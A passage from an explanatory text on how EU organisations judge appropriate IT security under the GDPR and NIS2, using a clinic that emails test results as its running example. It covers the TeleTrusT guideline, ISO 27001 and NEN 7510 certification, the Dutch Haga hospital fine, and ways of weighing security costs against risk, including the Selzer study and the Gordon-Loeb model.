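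A rating can also go out of date within two years. If a researcher broke an encryption method a month after TeleTrusT published a new edition, the printed rating would be wrong until the next revision. In 2018, TeleTrusT described only how measures move up from research to accepted rules. By 2023 it had added a final stage, in which a measure loses its recognition and organisations can no longer use it. The clinic needs to check between editions whether a measure has reached this stage.

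TeleTrusT rates measures one at a time, although attackers usually have to get past several. The task force does say that organisations must consider their security architecture as a whole, and the 2023 edition has an appendix on ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. UNINET's slides apply the idea to a ransomware attack in seven stages. Multi-factor authentication and prompt updates help keep the attacker out at the start, limited user rights slow the attacker down, and tested backups help the victim recover. Looking at the stages together would help the clinic more than separate ratings, because the clinic could see that it had spent heavily on the first stage and never tested its backups. But the appendix covers only ransomware.

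The scoring also leaves out organisational measures, such as training staff or handling incidents. TeleTrusT describes these in the guideline but points out that they are hard to place on the chart, because they often consist of written standards that hardly change. This is a gap for the clinic, where a receptionist sending a result to the wrong address is a more common danger than an attacker breaking the encryption.

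Small organisations have the most trouble using the guideline. UNINET's *Anwendbarkeit der TeleTrusT Handreichung zum „Stand der Technik“ in der Praxis* (2025), a set of workshop slides on the guideline, uses the example of a manufacturer with 56 employees, two sites and two IT staff who look after everything from production machines to office computers. The 2023 edition has 30 technical chapters. Two people could not introduce all the measures at once, and they cannot tell from the ratings where to start. TeleTrusT deliberately left out cost assessments, reasoning that only the organisation itself can weigh its need for protection against the expense.

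TeleTrusT does not claim to settle such cases. Its web page *"State of the art" in IT security* describes the guidelines as a starting point that cannot replace technical, organisational or legal advice in the individual case. ENISA's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, which announced the English edition, includes the same warning. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the catalogue as a shopping list, but CyberCompare wonders when the document then helps with a concrete decision. It still sees a use for the guidelines in arguing for a security budget.

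The manufacturer's two IT staff could use ENISA's risk levels to decide what to do first, use TeleTrusT's ratings to check that what they buy is not outdated, and write down why they postponed the rest.

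## Using ISO 27001 and other standards as evidence

Written reasons for every measure take time to produce and check, so many organisations would rather show a certificate. The best-known certificate in this field is for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management systems. Such a system is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to identify and treat its security risks. The clinic may first come across the standard as a customer, when it asks its email provider about security and receives a certificate in reply.

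### What a certificate shows

The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers. The mail company might limit the scope to the data centre that houses its servers. Its certificate would then not cover the support staff in another office who can open customers' mailboxes. The clinic therefore needs to read the scope before it relies on the certificate.

The organisation also chooses its security measures, which the standard calls controls. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs to address them, and compares its choice with the 93 controls in Annex A of the 2022 edition to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, with a reason for each control it includes and for each Annex A control it leaves out. It must also record there whether it has implemented the controls it needs, so a company can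 hold a certificate while some of its controls are still only planned.

Annex A describes most controls in a sentence or two and rarely names a technology. Its encryption control requires an organisation to define and implement rules for using cryptography effectively, including for managing keys. The mail company could meet this with rules that provide only for transport encryption, and a competitor could meet it with rules that require content encryption. Both could hold ISO 27001 certificates, although only the competitor keeps its own staff from reading HIV results.

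An independent certification body audits the system before issuing the certificate, normally returns every year, and repeats the full audit after three years. The auditors use samples to check whether the company assesses its risks, follows its own rules and corrects its mistakes. The certificate is therefore useful evidence under both the GDPR and NIS2, which require an organisation to weigh risks and measures continually. A company with a well-run system is more likely to have someone responsible for replacing an obsolete encryption protocol, and so less likely to keep using it.

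ISO 27001 also lets an organisation decide how much risk to accept, and its managers can approve the residual risk left after the chosen measures are in place. Under the GDPR, the relevant risk is harm to patients. A clinic that assessed only its own losses might rate one misdirected HIV result as a minor incident and accept the risk without breaching the standard. A clinic seeking certification should make sure its risk assessment covers what a leak would do to the patient.

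### Standards that go into more detail

ISO/IEC 27002 explains the purpose of each control in Annex A and how to introduce it. It consists of recommendations, so organisations cannot obtain a certificate for it. Sector standards are often more specific still, as the rules on logging in show:

- Annex A of ISO 27001 requires secure authentication (checking that users are who they claim to be) in line with the organisation's own access rules.
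- ISO 27002 recommends additional factors besides the password for critical systems.
- NEN 7510, the Dutch standard for information security in healthcare, calls for at least two factors in any system that processes personal health information.

A Dutch clinic that reads only ISO 27001 could conclude that a password is enough to protect its patient files, but NEN 7510 rules this out.

Belgium has added detail for healthcare institutions without writing a separate standard. eHealth's guidelines, *Implementatierichtlijnen MNM Zorginstellingen (ISO27001)* (2021), put healthcare-specific instructions beside the ISO 27001 controls. Under the control on security policies, for example, they state that information security covers personnel policy and accounting as well as health data.

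### Standards under the GDPR

An ISO 27001 certificate does not currently count as an approved certification under Article 32(3) of the GDPR. Under Article 42, a supervisory authority or the EDPB must approve the certification criteria, which must concern how an organisation processes personal data. Article 43 requires private certification bodies to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, processes and services. ISO 27001 auditors work under a different standard, for certifying management systems.

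The clinic can still show an ISO 27001 certificate to the supervisory authority, because the GDPR does not limit the kinds of evidence a controller may use. When an authority sets a fine, Article 83 requires it to consider whether the organisation followed an approved code or certification mechanism. An ISO 27001 certificate lacks that approved status, so it could at most count among the other circumstances of the case. Under Article 42(4), even an approved certificate does not reduce the controller's responsibility for complying with the GDPR.

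A standard can also carry weight without any certificate, if the authority uses it to judge what was appropriate.

### The Haga hospital case

In April 2018 HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, reported that staff had looked at a well-known patient's medical file without authorisation. The hospital's investigation found that 197 employees had opened the file, 100 of them unlawfully, though it later put the number who had done so unlawfully at 85. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the hospital's security and fined it €460,000 in June 2019.

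In *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens decided which measures were appropriate by turning to the "generally accepted" security standards for healthcare, NEN 7510 and NEN 7513. NEN 7513 covers the logging of actions on patient files. The authority had a further reason to use these standards because a Dutch decree requires healthcare providers to follow both. In a country without such a decree, an authority could still argue that a generally accepted standard shows what Article 32 requires, but the argument would be weaker.

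Staff at Haga could log in with two factors by holding a staff pass to a reader and entering a username, password and PIN. For the next four hours, the pass alone was enough at any workstation. But staff could also log in with only a username and password. The authority held that allowing this breached the standard, because the hospital had made two-factor login possible but not compulsory.

The hospital logged every action in the patient files but rarely checked the logs. From January to October 2018 it checked one file on its own initiative, that of the well-known patient, and six more at the request of patients or staff. It planned to check six randomly chosen files a year from 2019. The hospital estimated that the first three steps of a check took about eight hours, a third to a half of the total work. Six files would therefore take roughly 100 to 140 hours a year, in a hospital that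 had 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits in 2017. The authority found this clearly insufficient.

NEN 7510 specifies only that organisations should review logs "regularly", and the Haga hospital argued that such an open norm could not support a fine. The authority replied that Haga had not even followed its own policy of checking every two months, and it considered that policy too weak. Haga had meanwhile proposed weekly checks of all files that staff had opened through an emergency procedure, which gives them access beyond their normal rights. The authority accepted this part of the plan but still wanted more than six checks a year on the remaining files.

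The authority called the current state of the art decisive ("maatgevend") for which measures are appropriate. This goes further than Article 32, where the state of the art is one of several factors. But the authority used the point narrowly, to answer Haga's complaint that the checks were laborious because an employee had to go through the log line by line. It held that Haga had not shown that no suitable software existed, and that a hospital without such software had to organise the checks by hand. The standard determined what Haga had to do, while the state of the art affected how far it could use the effort involved as an excuse.

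Haga also argued that the missing measures had not caused the leak. This is somewhat persuasive for two-factor login, which keeps out a thief with a stolen password but does not stop curious employees with valid accounts. It is less so for the log checks, which might have deterred or caught the employees. The authority answered that Article 32 requires a set of measures that work together, and that both measures help prevent or detect unauthorised access.

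The fine started from a standard amount of €310,000, to which the authority added €75,000 for the seriousness and duration of the breach and another €75,000 for negligence. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague upheld the finding of an infringement but lowered the fine, Global Data Review reports. According to a summary in Holst, Advokater's *GDPR decisions* (2021), the court did not find the standard amount unreasonable. It reduced the two additions, bringing the total to €350,000, because the hospital had taken steps against unauthorised access and had introduced two-factor login during the objection procedure. The authority has also used the NEN standards against another hospital, OLVG, according to the law firm VBK's *Boete AP aan OLVG vanwege onvoldoende beveiligingsmaatregelen* (2021).

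### NIS2 and ENISA's guidance

NIS2 gives standards a more direct role. Article 21(1) names them as a factor, and Article 25 requires governments to encourage their use. Neither article makes a certificate proof of compliance.

The Commission set out detailed requirements for cloud providers and other digital services in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), published in June 2025, gives advice on how to meet each requirement and examples of evidence. A separate spreadsheet maps the requirements to ISO 27001, ISO 27002, the cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency NIST, two European technical documents and several national frameworks. The regulation does not cover the clinic, but it probably covers the company that hosts the clinic's mailboxes.

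Requirement 13.3, on physical access, shows how closely the regulation and ISO 27001 can match. The table lists the four parts of point 13.3.2 with the corresponding controls in Annex A of the standard and examples from the guidance.

| Regulation, point 13.3.2 | ISO 27001, Annex A | Examples in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Define and use security perimeters, based on the risk assessment | 7.1, physical security perimeters | Fences, barriers, patrols |
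| Protect those areas with entry controls | 7.2, physical entry | Key cards, biometric scanners, electronic entry with an audit trail |
| Secure offices, rooms and facilities | 7.3, securing offices, rooms and facilities | Zones for different levels of authorisation |
| Monitor the premises continuously for unauthorised access | 7.4, physical security monitoring | Cameras, guards or alarms at every access point |

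A mail company with an ISO 27001 certificate may therefore already have much of the evidence the guidance suggests: the risk assessment results, the physical measures themselves, and the procedures for granting, reviewing and withdrawing access.

The ISO controls only partly match the regulation. Point 13.3.3 requires the company to test its access controls regularly and after significant incidents. The guidance recommends tests in which someone tries to get past the controls, sometimes unannounced, and suggests keeping the results as evidence. None of the four ISO controls requires such a test. The company's certificate may also cover only one data centre, while the regulation applies to all the systems the company uses for its services. An organisation can also leave out an Annex A control if it gives a reason, but the regulation doesn't offer that option for the four duties. Even so, Moulinos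 and Theocharidou accept that fences and badge systems may make no sense for a company whose staff all work from home.

Moulinos and Theocharidou warn against reading the mapping as a measure of equivalence. It links related passages without assessing whether the standard fully covers the requirement. A company can use it to find gaps but has to fill them itself. The guidance as a whole is not legally binding, and a company may follow all of it and still fall short of the regulation, or comply by other means. National authorities decide how much evidence they want, and the guidance describes demanding every listed item as "a very strict approach to supervision".

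### Belgium and Germany

Belgium gives certificates the effect that the directive leaves out. The country's cybersecurity authority explains the system in the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ NIS2*, which dates from 2024. Essential entities must undergo regular assessment and can choose among three forms:

- a certificate under CyberFundamentals, a framework that the authority developed from several existing standards;
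- an ISO 27001 certificate from a certification body that the authority has approved;
- an inspection by the authority or a sector regulator.

A certified organisation is presumed to meet its cybersecurity obligations "until proven otherwise". An organisation may use a different standard, but must then show inspectors that it applies all the required measures, with a table mapping them to one of the two recognised frameworks. Important entities do not have to undergo regular assessment but can volunteer for it.

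Belgium has closed the gaps that ISO 27001 leaves open. *ISO 27001 in a NIS2 context in Belgium*, published by the certification body Brand Compliance, explains that the scope must cover the whole organisation, except for parts that are physically or technically separate, do not affect the risks of the rest, and appear in the documentation. The Statement of Applicability must show that the controls are equivalent to those of the relevant CyberFundamentals (CyFun) level. According to Brand Compliance, the organisation uploads its certificate and statement, and the authority checks the statement before it grants a label. ISO 27001 is therefore a second way to meet the Belgian list of controls. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, likewise describes the presumption as available for ISO 27001 "if aligned with CyFun".

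If the clinic were in Belgium, it would be presumed to comply with NIS2 only if its certificate covered the reception desk, where staff send most of the misdirected letters, as well as the IT department. Inspectors can visit essential entities at any time, but they would have to show that something was wrong. The presumption covers only the NIS2 duties, so if a receptionist leaked a test result, the data protection authority would still apply Article 32 of the GDPR.

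The clinic could require its mail company to hold one of the two certificates, which the FAQ expressly allows. The clinic would still be responsible for a failure, since, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, an organisation that outsources its IT remains legally responsible for it.

Germany gives certificates less weight than Belgium does. Its NIS2 law contains no general presumption that an organisation with an ISO 27001 certificate complies, so a certified German clinic would still have to show that its mail system reflects the state of the art. The law comes closer to the Belgian presumption only with the BSI's baseline standards for federal bodies and the sector standards that the BSI can recognise.

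The national frameworks that Moulinos and Theocharidou list in an annex vary as much. The German entry refers to an advisory on which requirements count as state of the art. Finland uses a recommendation for supervisory authorities and a tool for organisations to assess their own maturity. Greece has a ministerial decision that sets the requirements, as well as a handbook and a self-assessment tool. A company with sites in Belgium and Germany could use the same ISO 27001 audit in both countries, but it would be stronger evidence of compliance in Belgium.

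### The Commission's 2026 proposals

The Commission wants to extend something like the Belgian presumption to the whole EU. On 20 January 2026 it published two proposals, one to replace the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and the other to amend NIS2 (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act Review package*, 2026).

The 2019 act created a system of European certificates for technology products, services and processes. A hospital can buy a certified product, but it cannot obtain a certificate for its own security as a whole. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), the proposals would let entities obtain certificates under new European schemes for organisations. TechInformed quotes the Commission as saying that these certificates could give a "presumption of conformity"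 with NIS2 and other EU laws.

An ISO 27001 certificate would not automatically have this effect, because the presumption would attach to European schemes that have yet to be written. According to JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, the proposal would set timelines for developing new schemes, with a default of 12 months. Certification would remain voluntary, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects it to matter more, particularly in regulated sectors and public procurement.

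The amendments would also limit national additions to the Commission's implementing acts. A cloud provider could then expect the same detailed requirements in each member state, and a certificate would be easier to use across borders. The clinic may be more affected by the proposal's new class of "small mid-caps", companies slightly larger than medium-sized ones, which would be treated as important entities. With 250 staff, the clinic would probably move from the essential to the important class. In Belgium, it would then no longer need a regular assessment.

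The Parliament and the Council have to agree on both texts. ISC2 (2026), an association of cybersecurity professionals, still described them as proposals in June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith expects the NIS2 amendments to be final in early 2027. Member states would then have to change their own laws, so a clinic deciding on its security now should work with the current rules.

### Objections to standards as a benchmark

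Standards change slowly. ISO 27001 was published in 2005 and revised in 2013 and 2022, and organisations had until October 2025 to move their certificates from the 2013 edition to the 2022 one. Shortly before that deadline, a company could still show a valid certificate based on a twelve-year-old list of controls. That list had no control specifically for the use of cloud services, although many organisations had long since moved their email to the cloud.

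Committees also write standards by consensus, so a requirement that many members consider too demanding or too new is unlikely to be adopted. In the terms of the Kalkar ruling, this places most standards near the generally accepted rules of technology, below the state of the art. If an authority treated meeting a standard as enough to satisfy Article 32, organisations would have little reason to adopt a better method until their competitors had done so.

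A third objection is that organisations can satisfy a standard on paper. Haga's security policy cited the NEN standards, and the authority found that its access control policy met NEN 7510. The policy also called for regular log checks, which the hospital did not carry out. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed this. Certification bodies also have some reason to be lenient, since the organisations they audit pay them and can switch to a competitor.

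Defenders of standards can answer that ISO 27001 goes out of date more slowly than its list of controls in Annex A. The standard centres on a cycle of assessing risks, choosing measures, checking them and improving them, which requires an organisation to notice when a measure has become outdated. Supervisory authorities expect much the same. The Dutch lawyer Wijnant (2023) writes in *Zo zorg je voor passende informatiebeveiliging* that an organisation has to make its risk analysis part of such a cycle and be able to show that it carried out the analysis. The standard expressly allows organisations to look beyond Annex A, and one that takes the cycle seriously will do so.

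Standards can also be ahead of practice. When ENISA's 2018 guide reserved two-factor authentication for high risk, NEN 7510 had already called for it in all systems with personal health information, yet a large hospital in The Hague had not made it compulsory. A sector committee can set a stricter rule than most organisations in the sector follow because it knows how sensitive their data are.

Standards also make the law more predictable. Haga could have read in NEN 7510, long before the authority investigated, that it needed two-factor authentication, which Article 32 does not mention. A clinic without its own security experts can follow a published list more easily than a duty to keep up with the market, and a court can more easily check whether the authority applied the list evenly.

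The hardest objection to answer is that compliance may exist only on paper, because detecting this depends on how thoroughly someone checks. Belgium's rules on scope and its review of each Statement of Applicability make it harder to pass with a narrow certificate. But reviewing that document would not have revealed that nobody at Haga was reading the logs. An inspector would have had to ask for the results of the last few checks. The clinic can ask its mail company the same question, and will learn more from the answer than from the certificate.

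## Counting the cost and setting it against the risk

The clinic cannot work out from a maturity rating or a certificate how much to spend on its email. The GDPR and NIS2 require organisations to weigh cost against risk, but neither gives a formula.

### What counts as cost

The EDPB counts resources in general, including time and staff, towards the cost of implementation, and Selzer and colleagues add operation and maintenance. For content encryption, the clinic would therefore include the licences, the hours its IT staff spend setting up encryption keys, a support contract, and the yearly work of replacing lost keys.

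It is less clear whether side effects on daily work count as implementation costs. A doctor at another practice who cannot open an encrypted referral may phone the reception desk instead. The mail company's virus scanner cannot read encrypted messages, so the clinic may have to scan them on its own computers. Extra staff time fits the EDPB's wording. Lost income, for example from patients who move to a clinic with simpler email, fits less well because it is not spent on introducing or running the measure. The clinic could list these effects separately, so that an authority that rejects one can still follow the rest of the calculation.

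Some side effects save money. A few of Selzer and colleagues' interviewees mentioned that a virtual private network (VPN, an encrypted connection to the office network) let employees work from home, or that privacy training made processes more efficient. An organisation that counts the disruption but ignores the savings overstates the cost.

Cost also depends on timing. The EDPB warns that changing a system after it has been designed can be difficult and expensive. The clinic will probably pay less for content encryption if it asks for it when inviting bids for a new mail system than if it adds it two years later. An organisation that could have bought a feature at the start is in a weak position to argue that adding it later costs too much.

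### How far cost can excuse an organisation

According to the EDPB, a controller does not have to spend a disproportionate amount when a less demanding measure is also effective. If two encryption products protect test results equally well, the clinic may buy the cheaper one. But the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason to leave out data protection by design. The chosen measures must keep the processing in line with the GDPR's basic principles, including security, "independent of cost".

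On this view, the clinic cannot argue that it had no money to protect HIV results. If it can't afford any effective measure for email, it has to stop emailing results and use the post or a secure website. Selzer and colleagues also list stopping the processing as an option.

The EDPB's position seems stricter than recital 83 of the GDPR, which makes cost a factor in setting the level of security. If "effective" means reducing the risk to an acceptable level, the two mostly agree, because expensive improvements beyond that level are optional. They differ when every effective measure is expensive. The recital then leaves room for somewhat less security, while the EDPB expects the controller to pay for an effective measure or give up the processing. The EDPB was interpreting Article 25, not Article 32, so a controller could argue for the more lenient reading. The clinic would be taking a considerable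 risk by relying on that argument, because it handles health data.

### Affordability and value for money

A cost can be high compared with what an organisation can afford or with the protection it buys. A hospital group could easily pay a bill of €30,000, while a practice with three doctors might have to postpone hiring a nurse.

Under the GDPR, it is more convincing to read "costs of implementation" as a question of value for money than of what the controller can afford. Article 32 does not mention the controller's means. The EDPB applies the design duty to small businesses and multinationals alike, and says that its complexity varies with the processing operation. The harm to a patient whose test result leaks also does not depend on the clinic's wealth.

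Size still matters indirectly, because small organisations pay more per employee for the same protection. Selzer and colleagues estimate that introducing email encryption costs about €440 per employee in an organisation of 10 people, €71 in one of 250, and €46 in one of 5,000. A small practice can cite this higher cost per employee without mentioning its finances.

NIS2 lists an entity's size as a separate factor, so an organisation can argue from what it can afford more directly than under GDPR. But size is only a rough guide to means, since one clinic with 250 employees may be profitable and another close to insolvency. A clinic's mail system also comes under both laws, so a limited budget may help justify rejecting a measure under NIS2 but do little to persuade the data protection authority.

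### What 27 organisations pay

Selzer and colleagues tried to establish what appropriate security costs in practice. They chose three tasks that follow from Article 32: keeping personal data in emails confidential, making sure employees know and follow the data protection rules, and restricting physical access to personal data. In June and July 2020 they interviewed staff in several departments of one organisation, including purchasing and building management, and looked up suppliers' prices. This gave them a first estimate of what each measure costs.

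They then checked the estimates with 27 organisations in the EU. The sample covered three sectors (health, retail and services, and education and research) and three sizes (up to 10 employees, 11 to 250, and more than 500), with three organisations for each combination. They spoke to managing directors, data protection officers or information security officers. All but one were at least relatively sure of their figures, and 24 thought their costs would apply at least roughly to similar organisations.

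The researchers used these figures to calculate costs for three hypothetical organisations. They sorted the measures by the risk of the processing. The middle organisation has two sites and, like the clinic, 250 employees.

| Risk of the processing | 10 employees, 1 site | 250 employees, 2 sites | 5,000 employees, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €14,200 once, €2,000 a year | €109,000 once, €25,000 a year | €2.2 million once, €500,000 a year |
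| Medium | €25,200 once, €78,400 a year | €139,000 once, €211,000 a year | €2.46 million once, €1.31 million a year |
| High | €25,200–78,200 once, €78,400–201,000 a year | €259,000–277,000 once, €461,000–463,000 a year | €2.48 million once, €2.58 million a year |

The two smaller organisations have ranges at high risk because interviewees from organisations of those sizes tended to skip some measures or use cheaper alternatives.

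High-risk processing costs small organisations the most per employee. The smallest organisation pays between €7,800 and €20,100 per employee each year, the middle one about €1,850 and the largest €516. Some costs, such as the initial training of a data protection officer, hardly grow with the number of employees.

Most of the €460,000 a year that high-risk security would cost a clinic of this size goes on staff who register visitors at the gates. They cost €147,000 a year during the day and another €245,000 at night, which together make up about 85% of the total. Email encryption accounts for about 0.5%. The clinic needs to cost each measure separately, because the total is a poor reason to reject encryption.

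Selzer and colleagues point out that their list of measures is incomplete, so a full set would cost more. Their prices also date from 2020.

### Turning fines into an expected loss

To compare cost with risk, the researchers also had to express the risk to people in euros, and they used legal penalties as a stand-in. They found 85 fines in a public database, up to August 2020, in which authorities had cited Article 32. They estimated the yearly chance of a fine by comparing the number of fines with the number of enterprises in each size class, which Eurostat put at 22.6 million small, 1.69 million medium and 47,800 large.

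| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fine | €5,600 | €77,000 | €9 million |
| Range of fines | €980–20,000 | €2,500–460,000 | €2,000–204.6 million |
| One fine expected every | 5 million years | 100,000 years | 1,200 years |
| Expected fine per year | Less than 1 cent | Less than €1 | About €7,500 |
| Expected loss per year if a violation has a 25% chance | €2,230 | €20,000 | €2.25 million |

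The expected yearly fine is the average fine multiplied by the chance of being fined in a given year. For a medium-sized organisation, an average fine of €77,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance give an expected fine of 77 cents a year. The average for large companies is €9 million, but falls to €1.1 million without two very large British cases. The researchers warn against treating the estimates as precise, but even a thousand times the expected fine for a medium-sized organisation would be far below the €25,000 a year for low-risk security.

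They also looked at 13 court cases on compensation under the GDPR. The claimants received nothing in eight of them and an average of about €1,700 in the other five. Legal costs added about €1,600, so a successful claim cost an organisation about €3,300. None of the awards was specifically for a breach of Article 32.

In the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the chance of a fine with a 25% chance of a violation, in line with a survey of Italian companies, because many incidents never lead to a fine. For a medium-sized organisation, they added the average fine of €77,000 to the €3,300 for compensation and took a quarter of the total, which gives about €20,000 a year. This is still less than the yearly cost of low-risk security.

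That sum assumes that every violation leads to an average fine, which greatly overstates what the clinic would probably pay. It also assumes a single successful claim, although one stolen mailbox could expose thousands of patients. The €20,000 is therefore probably too high as a forecast of the clinic's own losses and too low as an estimate of the harm to its patients.

### Why fines are a poor proxy for harm

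Selzer and colleagues insist that the GDPR does not allow a purely economic weighing in favour of implementation costs. An organisation may consider cost when it selects measures, but its assessment has to focus on people's rights and freedoms. Article 32 is about the risk to people such as a clinic's patients, and an expected fine measures only the risk to the clinic. Selzer and colleagues acknowledge that if fines were the right measure, most organisations would be spending far too much on security.

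In the interviews, two of the 27 organisations reported at least 100 past data breaches that would require notification under current law, yet none of the 27 had ever received a GDPR fine. The patients or customers affected may have suffered harm that would not appear in the fines database.

The compensation cases have a similar gap. Most of the awards were for failing to obtain consent, so they are a poor guide to the psychological harm of having a diagnosis made public. The data are also skewed, because the database contains only fines that became public and court records omit private settlements. Organisations that authorities fined probably had weaker security than most, so the average fine may be higher than a typical organisation would face. The study also leaves out the expense of any further measures that authorities order an organisation to introduce.

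The interviewees had other reasons to invest. Nine said they needed the measures to win customers, and several wanted to protect their reputation or intellectual property. Those motives can produce good security, but they reflect the organisation's interests too. Six interviewees said their organisations adopted only what was absolutely necessary, and two put cost first. Most of the organisations had never considered the financial consequences of a breach.

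### Encrypting the clinic's email

The clinic can use the study's estimate for content encryption, which for 250 employees is about €17,700 to introduce and €2,300 a year to run. Over five years that comes to €29,200, or €5,840 a year, which is about €23 per employee per year. The study's lowest and highest estimates give a range of €21 to €26. Each new hire costs another €45, so hiring 25 people a year would add less than €5 to the annual cost per employee.

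Users' time could change the result more than any of these figures. The study groups costs under personnel, suppliers, hardware and software, and other items, with no separate heading for users' lost time. If 100 employees each lost one minute a day to encrypted mail over 220 working days, and an hour of their time cost €35, the clinic would lose about €12,800 a year. That is more than twice the price of the encryption itself, and it would raise the total to about €75 per employee. The clinic would do well to test the product with a few receptionists before signing a contract.

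The clinic then has to compare the cost with the risk. Take a chain of garden centres that also has 250 employees and pays the same price. Suppose a break-in at the mail company would expose the messages of 2,000 people, and content encryption cuts the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1%. With these invented percentages, encryption would spare an average of 20 people a year from exposure, at €292 per person.

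For the garden centres, €292 would stop a stranger from learning that someone had ordered a lawnmower. Transport encryption, which is on Selzer and colleagues' low-risk list, is enough for data like that and costs about €400 once and €263 a year. For the clinic, €292 could keep an HIV diagnosis from an employer or a relative, which is hard to call disproportionate. The clinic would reach the same view if the cost per person were several times higher, so its decision is less sensitive to the invented percentages than it first appears, although courts have already been asked whether the GDPR always requires content encryption for such messages.

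Encryption also reduces only some of the clinic's risks. If the receptionist sends a result to the wrong address, the software may encrypt it for the wrong person. General privacy training addresses that risk better, but it costs an organisation of this size about €35,700 a year, roughly six times as much as the encryption. Estimates for the training range from €9,300 to €62,100, so the clinic would need its own quotes. It should not treat encryption as a substitute for training, because the two protect patients against different mistakes.

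### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists have a standard way of working out how much a company should spend on security if it cares only about its own losses. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, published the model in 2002. A company chooses the amount of spending that gives it the highest net benefit:

Net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Here v is the chance of a breach without any additional spending, L is the company's loss if one happens, and z is the additional spending. S(z, v) is the chance of a breach after the company spends z. The formula takes the expected loss that the spending avoids and subtracts the spending itself. Each additional euro reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, so the company should stop when the next euro would avoid less than one euro of expected loss.

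Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of functions S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. For example, suppose the chance of a breach falls exponentially with spending z, so that S = v × e^(−az), where a measures how well the spending works. The best amount is then ln(a × v × L) / a. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(k) / k, where k = a × v × L. That share is largest when k = e, where it equals 1/e.

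The 37% is a ceiling, though people sometimes quote it as a recommended budget. It also doesn't hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one for which the best amount reached 50%.

Applying the model to the clinic shows what happens when someone else bears the harm. Suppose the clinic has a 25% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it €80,000 in fines and compensation, an expected loss of €20,000 a year. Suppose also that every €10,000 it spends cuts the remaining chance of a breach by 63% (a = 1/10,000). The clinic minimizes its own total cost by spending about €6,900 a year, which lowers the chance of a breach to 12.5%.

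Suppose that a breach would also cause €1 million of harm to patients, for example €500 for each of 2,000 people. The total expected loss is then €270,000 a year, and the best amount to spend rises to about €33,000. Spending that much lowers the chance of a breach to just under 1%. The additional €26,000 would avoid about €125,000 of expected harm each year, nearly all of it to patients. A clinic that counts only its own losses has no reason to spend it.

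In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to cover harm to outsiders. They found that the best amount to spend then rises by at most 37% of the expected harm to outsiders. For the clinic, that limit would be about €92,000, well above the additional €26,000.

Fines and compensation could in principle correct the clinic's incentives by making it pay for the harm it causes, but with an expected fine of less than a euro a year, they fall far short. Article 32 deals with the problem more directly by requiring organisations to choose their measures according to the risk to people. The model helps explain why the law needs such a rule, but it is much less useful for setting the clinic's budget, because the clinic can't observe how each extra euro changes its chance of a breach and has no agreed price for a patient's distress.

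### What NIS2 costs organisations

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) for its NIS2 proposal estimated that companies new to the rules would increase their ICT security spending by at most 22% in the first years, and those already covered by the previous directive by 12%. Economic modelling for the review suggested that the new rules could reduce the cost of incidents by €11.3 billion. In the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020), internal reviewers gave a draft of the assessment an overall verdict of "positive with reservations".

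*Assessing the economic cost of EU initiatives on cybersecurity*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, puts the additional cost of NIS2 to businesses at €31.2 billion a year. The Commission's €11.3 billion measures the losses companies avoid and comes from a different model, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show whether the directive costs more than it saves. An individual clinic can't use either figure to work out what it should spend.

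*NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), ENISA's latest survey of cybersecurity spending, collected data from 1,080 professionals in sectors that NIS2 treats as highly critical. Cybersecurity took up 9% of IT budgets, and median spending was €1.5 million per organisation. Large enterprises made up 83% of the sample, so the median is a poor guide for a clinic with 250 employees. The percentage is also a poor benchmark, because a clinic could match it and still send HIV results without content encryption.

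In the survey, 70% of respondents said compliance with regulation had driven their investment over the past year. ENISA still used this figure in its 2026 report on the state of cybersecurity, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea* (2026). The figure fits the argument about incentives, since organisations seem to be motivated more by the law than by estimates of their own losses. It is harder to reconcile with the tiny expected fines in the study by Selzer and colleagues. However, the survey is later and also covers NIS2 and other newer laws, and managers may worry more about a rare large fine or an inspection than the average fine suggests.

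Many organisations find skilled staff as hard to get as money. Philippou and colleagues found that security specialists made up only 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share in the survey's history, and that spending was shifting towards technology and outside services. Smaller organisations named tight budgets and a lack of skilled staff as equally serious obstacles to meeting NIS2. In the previous year's survey, 34% of smaller organisations said they would be unable to ask for the extra budget they needed, according to Global Security Mag's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024).

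As a result, 51% of the smaller organisations took over three months to install critical security updates on critical systems, and 63% had not assessed or tested their security in the past year. A shortage of staff is an implementation cost under the EDPB's definition, and the clinic can record it as one. But the update is often free, so an authority may ask why the clinic did not pay its mail company to install it.

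### What the written record should contain

The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the controller bears the burden of proving that its measures were appropriate, as European Law Blog (2024) explains. A controller without measurable indicators can rely on its written reasoning, which the EDPB accepts as an alternative. For the clinic's email, the record could look like this:

| What to record | The clinic's entry |
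|---|---|
| Data and purpose | Test results and referral letters to patients and outside doctors, sent daily |
| Possible harm | Very high if a stranger reads a result, high if someone alters one, medium if email stops for a day |
| Likelihood | Medium, with the reasons and the incidents that support it |
| Options | Transport encryption alone, content encryption, a secure website, or no results by email |
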